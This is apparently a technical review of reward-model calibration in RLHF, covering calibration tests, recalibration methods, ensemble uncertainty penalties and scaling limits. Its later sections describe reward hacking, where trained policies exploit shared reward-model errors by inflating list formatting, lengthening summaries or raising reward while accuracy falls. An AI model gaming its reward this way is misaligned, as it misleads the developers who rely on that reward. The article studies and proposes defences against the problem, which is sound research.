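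The best-known result showing good calibration comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022). In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they trained preference models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between responses. To test calibration, they held out 35% of the data instead of the usual 5% and compared the models' accuracy at each score gap with the sigmoid of that gap. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

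We would expect this good result from the theory, because most of the usual causes of overconfidence were absent. Each label was one worker's choice rather than a majority vote, the loss was the log score, training typically stopped after one pass, and the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. However, the test could measure only calibration and not honesty, because each pair had just one vote.

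Bai and colleagues trust their preference models' probabilities only for responses like those in the training data. On a separate set of comparisons, the models chose correctly 86% of the time, but in a few cases they gave the wrong response a very high probability. In the worst case, the model scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections far above an honest "I don't know". Anthropic researchers had written the wrong answer by hand, while the training data contained only text from language models.

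Bai and colleagues also report that their models become less calibrated at higher scores, but the evidence for this is weaker. Accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. It should fall even for an honest model, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores and people will often disagree about them. Bai and colleagues list this as one of three possible reasons for the drop. To show miscalibration, they would have to compare accuracy on high-scoring and low-scoring pairs with the same score gap.

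### Picking the best of four

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) extends calibration from pairs to rankings. A model is *sub-k calibrated* if, for any $k$ of the items, each possible order occurs as often as the model predicts. With $k = 2$, this is calibration on pairs. A model is *top-k calibrated* if the same holds for the items in the first $k$ places. Calibration on full rankings implies both properties, but calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on which item ranks first.

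Reversing the roles of the model and the people in one of the paper's examples shows why this matters for reward models. Suppose a third of people rank three responses ABC, a third rank them CBA, and the rest divide evenly among the other four orders. People then split 50–50 on every pair, so an honest Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts that each is the favourite of 33% of people. In fact, A and C are each the favourite of 42%, and B is the favourite of 17%.

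Thies and colleagues tested public Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. They converted the four scores into probabilities of being best with the *Plackett-Luce* model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r_j}}.$$

They then put the probabilities for all four positions into ten equal-width bins and computed the ECE. The models' ranking by ECE correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with their leaderboard ranking. The correlation was strongest for the safety scores and the scores for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that small errors ruin a response completely in the last two categories, so a model's confidence is a weaker indicator of whether the response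 is correct.

Some of the overall correlation may follow from how ECE is calculated. A model that is always certain and picks the right response a fraction $a$ of the time gives probability 1 to one position and 0 to the other three, so its pooled ECE is $(1 - a)/2$. For very confident models, a lower ECE therefore just reflects higher accuracy. Pooling also makes models look better calibrated, since one that is certain but wrong 30% of the time gets an ECE of only 0.15. The paper reports individual results only for the ten best-calibrated models, so it doesn't show the range across the leaderboard.

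Another problem is that the formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the scores, without exponentiating them first. This would be wrong for a Bradley-Terry model. Scores of 2.00 and 1.15 would give the better response a probability of 0.63, and scores of −3.00 and −3.85 would give it 0.44, although the correct probability for both pairs is 0.70. The paper notes elsewhere that models often output the logarithms of the Plackett-Luce strengths, so the experiment may have used the correct formula.

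A smaller experiment in the same paper tested how using a single score per item affects calibration. On two small datasets, one of film ratings and one of German political parties, separate classifiers for each pair of items were well calibrated on pairs. Calibration was poor when Thies and colleagues converted the classifiers' predictions into one strength per item.

### Open reward models as simulated annotators

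*How Humans Help LLMs* contains a less formal check. To study how companies could detect careless annotators, it took realistic values of $p^*$ from two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Beaver model for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model for Skywork's own preference data. Because the raw probabilities might be overconfident, the paper corrected them by *histogram binning*. It sorted half the pairs into 30 equal-sized bins by predicted probability, then replaced each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. On the other half, the corrected probabilities matched the observed frequencies better than the raw ones did for both models.

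Correcting a reward model's calibration matters when a company uses the model to decide how many of an annotator's labels to check against those of an expert with the same preferences. The agreement signal is proportional to $(p^* - 0.5)^2$, where $p^*$ is the true preference probability, and the number of labels to check is inversely proportional to the square of that signal. If the reward model gives a probability of 0.9 when the true one is 0.7, the company will think it needs only a sixteenth as many checks as it does.

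After binning, most PKU pairs had probabilities near 0.5, and the paper concludes that preferences on these pairs are vague. But a reward model that couldn't tell the responses apart would also end up near 0.5 after binning, even if every annotator had a clear preference. One vote per pair isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Each reward model also comes from the same project as its dataset, so it had probably seen many of the test pairs in training.

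### Other meanings of "calibration"

Papers on reward models also use "calibrated" in senses unrelated to honest probabilities. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's "calibrated reward" as the share of the original policy's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting as half. If the policy writes four responses with equal probability and their scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, the calibrated rewards are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would give the same result.

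This removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Balashankar and colleagues show that it is also the right reward for maximising the win rate against the original policy, as judged by the reward model. But it keeps only the order of the scores, so a response that 51% of people prefer to every alternative gets nearly the same reward as one that 99% prefer, as happens with majority labels. An honest estimate of the human win rate would average the preference probabilities.

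Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM* (unrelated to the role-playing model ChARM), use "calibration" to mean removing a reward model's bias towards particular language models. They compared five reward models with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models' answers, and found that some language models got higher reward scores than their Arena ratings justified. Their method finds a constant $\Delta$ to add to the overrated model's scores, so that the average predicted win rate

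$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(d + \Delta)\big]$$

matches the win rate implied by the Arena ratings. (For each prompt, $d$ is the overrated model's score minus a reference model's, and the average runs over all prompts.) The reward model then trains further on pairs labelled with the adjusted scores. This raised the Skywork model's accuracy on chat pairs in the benchmark RM-Bench from 68.7% to 73.9%. The reward model with the least bias to begin with did not improve overall.

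CHARM uses human votes and the sigmoid, so it is closer to ordinary calibration than InfAlign is. However, it matches only one average. If people split evenly on every prompt, a reward model that assigns probabilities of 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half gets no correction, because its average is already right. The retraining step also discards the probabilities, since it treats a response with an adjusted probability of 0.55 as the certain winner.

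*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses "calibration" to mean removing the effect of response length. This correction improved nearly all of 33 Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench. *PEBS* (2026) uses the word to mean adjusting to differences in how individual raters use a rating scale.

### Recalibrating after training

Developers can correct a reward model's probabilities without retraining it by fitting a curve that maps the score gap $d$ to observed votes on held-out pairs. *Temperature scaling* divides every gap by a constant $T$ before applying the sigmoid. *Platt scaling* uses $\sigma(ad + b)$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. *Histogram binning* groups pairs by score gap and uses the observed vote frequency in each group.

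Suppose a reward model produces only three sizes of gap, equally often, and the third column below gives the fraction of held-out votes that agree with its preferred response. Minimising the log score gives $T = 3.2$ for temperature scaling, and $a = 0.22$ and $b = 0.27$ for Platt scaling:

| Gap | Plain sigmoid | Observed frequency | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
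| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| **ECE** | 0.18 | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |

Temperature scaling corrects most of the overconfidence with a single number. Binning looks perfect in the table because it is tested on the same votes that were used to set its values. With 100 held-out votes per bin, its frequencies would differ from the true ones by about 0.04 on average, so it would probably do no better than temperature scaling on new pairs. Binning needs more data than temperature scaling, but it can correct a curve of any shape.

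The $b$ in Platt scaling is useful here only because each gap is the score of the response the model prefers minus the score of the other. If every pair appears in both orders, symmetry forces $b$ to zero and Platt scaling becomes temperature scaling. If the chosen response always comes first, every outcome is 1 and the fit pushes all the probabilities towards 1.

None of these corrections makes the reward model better at telling responses apart. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keep pairs in the same order of confidence, and binning merges the pairs within each bin. If one pair with a gap of 2 has a $p^*$ of 0.9 and another has 0.5, all three methods give both pairs the same probability. At best that probability is 0.7, which is calibrated but wrong by 0.2 for both pairs. Only temperature scaling also gives each response its own corrected score.

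The correction also depends on the pairs used to fit it. If a reward gap of 2 means 70% agreement on chat questions and 94% on mathematics, a curve fitted to equal numbers of both will give 82%, which is too high for chat and too low for mathematics. Fitting the curve to a benchmark with accepted answers would leave the model overconfident on questions of taste.

The kind of label used for recalibration matters for the same reason. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested this on ratings of cyberbullying severity, with five annotators per comment. Recalibrating a model on majority labels reduced its squared error against the annotators' label distribution from 0.294 to 0.182, about half of the possible improvement. A more flexible curve reduced it to 0.164. Majority labels can therefore help a very overconfident model, but they are still the wrong target, so it is better to fit the curve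 to individual votes when they are available.

### Objectives without a multi-rater test

For most training objectives, there appears to be no published comparison between the trained model's probabilities and several human votes on the same pair:

| Objective | Closest available test | Compared with several human votes per pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Zhang and colleagues: average confidence on agreed pairs, ties and divisive pairs | Partly |
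| Ensembles that vote | *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*: squared error against vote shares | Yes, but with few votes per pair |
| Margin, hinge, squared and weighted losses | Accuracy on held-out preferences | No |
| Judges trained to imitate verdicts | Accuracy on preference benchmarks | No |
| Judges rewarded for correct verdicts | Calibration of answers to factual and mathematical questions | No |
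| Judges rewarded with a scoring rule | *Judging with Confidence*: ten AI-generated labels per pair | Only with the human majority |
| Token-level rewards | Quality of the trained policy | No |
| Rating distributions | Accepted answers, single users' reactions, or detection of divisive pairs | No test of the probabilities |

Process reward models are missing from the table because they predict whether a solution will succeed, which developers can test by sampling continuations.

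*Judging with Confidence* used an AI model for its labels because most existing datasets don't have enough human votes per pair to estimate probabilities reliably. But estimating a model's average error takes much less data than estimating $p^*$ for each pair. With two votes on each of 500 pairs, the product formula at the start of this section has a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to distinguish an honest model from one that is wrong by 0.2 on every pair. Zhang and colleagues have released the individual votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so researchers could run this test on any reward model that wasn't trained on those pairs.

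## Optimising a policy against uncertain rewards

The damage from a wrong probability depends on how the policy's training uses it. Some methods use only the order of the scores, while others also use the size of the gaps between them. A miscalibrated reward model can therefore be harmless with the first kind of method but seriously harm training with the second.

### When the size of a reward matters

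Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, but standard RLHF also depends on the gaps. With a KL penalty of weight $b$ for moving away from the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the optimal policy is well known, and Hahami and colleagues start from it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/b}.$$

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the policy's probabilities, because they must still sum to one. Doubling every gap between scores has the same effect as halving $b$. Developers usually choose $b$ by trying several values, so they would compensate for a uniformly overconfident reward model without noticing.

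Majority labels come close to this harmless case. The table shows how often the optimal policy picks the more popular of two responses that were equally likely at the start:

| Preference probability $p^*$ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gaps, $b = 1$ | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gaps from majorities of five, $b = 1$ | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Gaps from majorities of five, $b = 2$ | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

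Taking the majority of five votes roughly doubles every gap, so doubling $b$ almost undoes it.

No single value of $b$ can correct the distortion when it varies across prompts. Suppose people split 70–30 on every pair, but half the prompts are labelled by one vote per pair and the other half by the majority vote of 25 people. With $b = 1$, the policy picks the popular response 70% of the time on the single-vote prompts and 98% on the others. Raising $b$ to 4.8 lowers the 98% to 70%, but it also lowers the 70% to 54%.

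GRPO would treat both halves alike, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. While the standard deviation stays fixed, dividing by it has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $b$ by it. If the standard deviation is 0.5 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, the KL penalty is effectively ten times weaker on the second, where the responses hardly differ and the reward differences are most likely to be noise. So the division corrects errors of scale between prompts, but it also discards accurate information about how much the choice of response matters on each prompt.

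Errors that vary between responses to the same prompt are worse. A reward model that overrates long answers can rank the responses incorrectly, and no choice of $b$ or rescaling fixes this, even for best-of-n.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

One defence is to discount a high score when it is uncertain. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of one formula.

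Treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution $p$. Imagine an adversary who can replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, at a cost of $b$ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\}.$$

To find the minimum, let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/b}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$ and rearranging gives

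$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) = b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - b \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big].$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is zero at $Q = Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r = -b \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big].$$

When $b$ is very large, the adversary can barely change $p$, and $\tilde r$ is approximately the mean. As $b$ approaches zero, the adversary can change $p$ without restriction, and $\tilde r$ falls to the lowest possible reward. If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the formula becomes $\mu - s^2/(2b)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2b)$.

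The variance rule can go badly wrong when the scores are not Gaussian. Suppose eight members of an ensemble score a response 3 and two score it −1, so the mean is 2.2 and the variance 2.56:

| $b$ | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.60 |

At $b = 0.1$, the variance rule scores the response −10.6, although no ensemble member scores it below −1. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the rule as a default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula.

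They also use the same $b$ for the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's, and acknowledge that this is for simplicity. In practice the two values can be far apart. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n worked best with $\lambda = 0.5$, which corresponds to $b = 1$. Most of their main reinforcement-learning runs used $b = 0.01$, for which the formula gives $\lambda = 50$.

With the two tied together, a wrong variance can change which response wins. Take $b = 0.5$ and two responses that the original policy writes equally often:

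| | Mean | Variance | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Response B | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Response A, variance understated | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

With the correct variances, the optimal policy picks A 31% of the time. If the reward model understates A's variance as 0.25, the policy picks A 67% of the time, almost as often as with no penalty (73%). A small ensemble can make this mistake by chance. Hahami and colleagues note that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. The policy favours A when A's estimated variance is below 0.6, and an estimate from five independent Gaussian scores will fall below that about a third of the time, even if their mean is exactly right.

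### When a penalty is justified

Hahami and colleagues treat $e^{r/b}$ as the probability that a response is "optimal" and average over the possible rewards. This gives a second formula, $b \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/b}]$, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. Under this formula, A would score 3.0 and B 1.6. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine whether to reward or penalise uncertainty.

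A developer who only wants the highest average reward needs neither formula. A policy's expected reward is linear in $r$, so averaging over the uncertainty in $r$ leaves only its mean. This holds even when choosing the highest-scoring of many responses, provided each mean is an honest expectation given the evidence. For an unfamiliar response, that expectation would already be close to the average for responses of its kind. A penalty helps in practice because trained reward models instead give unfamiliar responses extreme scores, which the penalty partly corrects.

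This argument applies only to epistemic uncertainty. Suppose half of all raters would give one response a reward of 4 and the other half would give it 0, while everyone would give a second response 1.5. The divisive response has the higher average (2.0), but at $b = 0.5$ its effective reward is 0.35. More data would not change that, because the variance comes from real disagreement. A policy trained this way learns to write responses that nobody minds, which some developers may want, but this doesn't protect against errors in the reward model. Ordinary ensembles avoid the problem because each member predicts how people vote on average, and the spread between members comes from limited data and random seeds.

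### What ensembles prevent

Researchers usually test these defences with a "gold" reward model, a large model that stands in for human raters. They train a smaller reward model on its choices, optimise a policy against the smaller model, and track the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced this setup. The gold score rises at first and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. This is *overoptimisation*, also called reward hacking. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point.

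Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, all three rules gave final gold scores up to about 75% higher than single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced its performance considerably.

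Random label flips are a mild test, though, because they have no pattern that every member could learn. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. On held-out summary comparisons, the 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate (71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8). Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

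Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds worked best. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, the chosen response beat the original policy's 90.0% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. It made little difference whether the members' rewards were averaged or combined by a more cautious rule. In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was least common with the ensembles that used different pretraining seeds, but it still occurred. Some of it was not detected by an evaluator trained on the same preference data and was visible only when an unrelated language model judged the results.

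Some habits fooled every member:

- When the policy trained for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped their numbers.

According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

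*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit with a panel of language models as evaluators. The panel gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

### Why agreement proves little

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this by splitting each ensemble member's error into a shared part and an individual part. Averaging shrinks only the individual parts, which are also the only source of the spread between members.

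This is enough to produce the mistake about response A. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.95 and each of five members adds an independent error with a variance of 0.25. The ensemble's mean then has an error variance of $0.95 + 0.25/5 = 1.0$. But the members' scores have a variance of only about 0.25, so a developer who puts that number into the formula will choose A. Adding members doesn't help, because the variance of their scores stays at about 0.25 while the mean's error variance never falls below 0.95.

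Analysing the ensemble's scores cannot reveal the errors that all its members share. If every member overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as those unbiased members would give if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding shared errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions. One stronger judge is not enough, because its own errors look just like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside judges with independent errors would be enough, for the same reason that two independent votes are enough to test honesty.

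*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the reward models in an ensemble share a bias, then as the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the biased average reward.

Another approach measures unfamiliarity directly instead of inferring it from disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict a fixed random network's output on familiar data and makes larger errors on new data. The paper proves that subtracting a penalty based on this error improves best-of-n sampling, but only in a deliberately simplified setting that it says is not a realistic model of language.

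### Down-weighting uncertain responses

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and reduces the influence of uncertain responses on the policy's updates. Its method, UARM, trains a reward model to predict quantiles of numerical ratings. It then applies *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out ratings to choose intervals wide enough to contain 90% of them.

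UARM converts each interval into a noise variance $v_i$ and subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards to get a signal variance $s^2$. If $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, the advantage that GRPO uses to update the policy becomes

$$A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

If noise explains nearly all the differences within a group, $s$ is close to zero and so are all the advantages. This corrects GRPO's tendency to amplify trivial differences and may be the method's best feature.

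Pan and colleagues motivate it with another problem. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model scores a good answer 8 and a verbose one 20. The good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the verbose one +1.66. The good answer's advantage is negative because the score of 20 raises the group's mean to 9. Pan and colleagues instead blame GRPO's standardisation for amplifying the unreliable score, but dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage in the group equally and, in a group of four, keeps any advantage below 1.74.

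UARM leaves that mean unchanged. If the verbose answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have a variance of 1, the verbose answer's advantage drops to 0.40, which is a large improvement. But the good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, so training discourages it slightly more than before. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the mean would help.

UARM also appears to convert intervals to variances incorrectly. A 90% Gaussian interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but UARM divides the full width by 1.645, which gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance. The intervals describe the spread of ratings, so they include disagreement between raters as well as the reward model's uncertainty.

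On the half of the test responses where each method was most confident, UARM predicted ratings better than every alternative on all three datasets. On HelpSteer, for example, it explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings, against 52.7% for the best alternative. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the reward model, and they leave training a policy to future work. They add that a severe shift in the policy's responses could make the intervals unreliable.

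### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can get a better reward when the first is uncertain, instead of discounting it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare pairs of responses and sent the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

Their reward model computes a log-odds gap $g$ and an uncertainty $u$, which starts at 1 and grows as a pair gets further from the training data, and outputs $g/u$. A gap of 2.2 gives a 90% preference probability on a familiar pair but 81% on a pair with $u = 1.5$. Dividing by $u$ moves the preference towards an even split, as an honest expectation should, without penalising either response. They send pairs to the judge when $u$ is high, not when $g$ is near zero, because a near-zero gap can reflect real disagreement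 between people, which a better judge can't resolve.

| | Reward model only | Share of pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 87.3 | 24% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RM-Bench accuracy | 68.0 | 44% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| Policy's win rate on Arena-Hard | 28.1 | 18% | 29.8 | 28.5 |

Sending uncertain pairs to the judge was clearly better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs on the two reward-model benchmarks. The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, but sending them was still better when computation time was equal. On RewardBench, 540 seconds of computation gave 90.6% with uncertain pairs and 89.1% with random ones.

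The evidence that routing improves policies is weaker. Sending 6% of pairs to the judge at random lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.1% to 26.5%, even though the judge is far more accurate than the reward model. So noise between training runs may be about as large as the gain from routing.

How the judge's verdicts are converted into probabilities could also matter. Xu and colleagues turn "the first response is better" into a probability close to 1, and only "tie" into 0.5. Suppose preferences on a pair split 70–30 and the judge correctly picks the more popular response. If the assigned probability is 0.99, the implied reward gap is 4.6 instead of 0.85. The training algorithm uses the size of these gaps, so the routed pairs can have about five times too much influence on the policy.

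### A calibrated judge as the reward

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* tracks a reward's calibration while a policy trains against that reward. FuturixAI ran the study on its own product, a *decision model* made by adding a trained output layer to a 27-billion-parameter language model. Given a mathematics problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, the model outputs the probability that the final answer is correct, without generating any text.

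The team averaged the probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then calibrated it with Platt scaling fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions from other models. They kept the calibration fixed afterwards.

Before training any policy, the team compared three sources of probabilities. One was the decision model. Another was the same underlying language model, judging through the probability of its verdict token. The third was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with ordinary scalar scores. Each got the same 100 labels for calibration. Lower Brier scores are better, and the scores are comparable only within a row:

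| Brier score | Scalar model | Verdict token | Decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (is this answer correct?) | 0.217 | 0.222 | **0.184** |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.373 | **0.297** |
| RM-Bench | **0.079** | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| RewardBench 2 | **0.153** | 0.215 | 0.214 |

The decision model did best at judging correctness, while the scalar model scored much higher on the two benchmarks most similar to the 26 million preference pairs it was trained on. Without calibration, the sigmoid of the scalar model's single score was useless as a probability of correctness on PPE, because it averaged 0.90 when 47% of the answers were correct.

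The team then trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems. They used GRPO without the division by spread, so the rewards kept their scale. Only the reward differed between runs:

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Verdict token | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Decision model | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 |
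| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 |

(Percentage of problems solved on one attempt.)

The random reward is an important control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with a meaningless reward. Here the random reward produced no significant gain. The decision model raised MATH500 accuracy by a statistically significant 4.65 points, about as much as rewarding answers that match the answer key.

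The decision model also stayed better calibrated than the verdict-token judge as the policy changed. Over the 25,600 solutions each policy wrote in training, the decision model had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the judge. There was no sign of reward hacking. The decision model's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, while the judge's was 0.09 to 0.13 below.

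The results don't settle whether the better probabilities trained a better policy. The decision model led the verdict-token judge by 1.3 points on MATH500, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run. There are good reasons to expect a small difference. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so undervaluing every solution to a problem by the same amount has no effect. In 57% of the groups, the eight solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was nothing useful to learn from either judge. The order of solutions within mixed groups did matter. When only one of the eight was correct, the decision model ranked it highest 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the verdict-token judge.

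The calibration failed on hard problems. The team trained another policy on the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly got wrong, with the decision model's probability plus partial credit for correct steps as the reward. The decision model gave the solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, and one trained on the same problems with the answer key scored 75.3%, but this difference was not significant either.

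A change in the base rate could explain much of the overconfidence. In the calibration data, 36% of the solutions were correct. If that share fell to 17%, and the model's scores for correct solutions and for incorrect solutions were each distributed as before, solutions with a previously calibrated score of 0.50 would be correct only 27% of the time. The same mechanism could explain why the model was underconfident on the full set of problems, most of which the original policy solved at least half the time. The team suggests recalibrating on about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems.

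The study covers one small policy and one subject. The judge is about 16 times larger than the policy, so some of the gain may come simply from a strong model teaching a weak one. The study did not train a policy with the scalar reward model, so it doesn't show how ordinary RLHF would have compared.

### When the policy leaves the training data

A fully honest estimator would not be affected by such shifts, because its probability equals $p^*$ for every pair. But a strictly proper loss guarantees honesty only on inputs that the training distribution covers, and only with unlimited data. Errors on very rare responses barely affect the loss, but optimising the policy then makes those responses common.

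Suppose the original policy writes responses with some odd flaw once in 10,000 times. Raters don't care about the flaw, but the reward model overrates it by one point, so it predicts a 73% preference where people split evenly. All other responses are equally good. On a test set of random pairs, this error adds about 0.00001 to the Brier score, and nobody would notice it. The policy's outputs are another matter:

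| Policy | Share of responses with the flaw |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.01% |
| Best of 64 | 0.6% |
| Best of 12,500 | 71% |
| KL penalty $b = 1$ | 0.03% |
| KL penalty $b = 0.1$ | 69% |

Best-of-n sampling returns a response at most $n$ times as often as the original policy writes it, so the reward model's average squared error is at most $n$ times larger on the selected responses than on the original policy's. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $b$, overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds by $e^{1/b}$, or about 22,000 at $b = 0.1$.

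More preference data help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence from the original policy is at most $K$. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The gain is then at most

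$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ term limits how strongly the policy can favour good responses. The $M$ term arises because the comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of that many Gaussian draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Even in the most generous case, $p = 1$, increasing the comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the ceiling by only 8%.

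The bound holds however the developer fits the reward model, so no choice of loss can raise it. An honest reward model would still be valuable near the bound, because it would give an average score to responses it has no evidence about. The policy's true reward would then level off instead of falling.

Real rewards are not independent, and a reward model can learn from one response about similar ones, so this formula can't give an exact KL budget. But the shape it predicts fits experiments well. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score.

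Collecting new votes on the current policy's responses addresses the shift directly. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, which would add unfamiliar responses to the preference data. A random sample is also necessary, because the uncertain pairs will never include the reward model's confident errors. Two independent votes per pair in that sample would show how far the reward model's probabilities are from $p^*$ on the current policy's responses.
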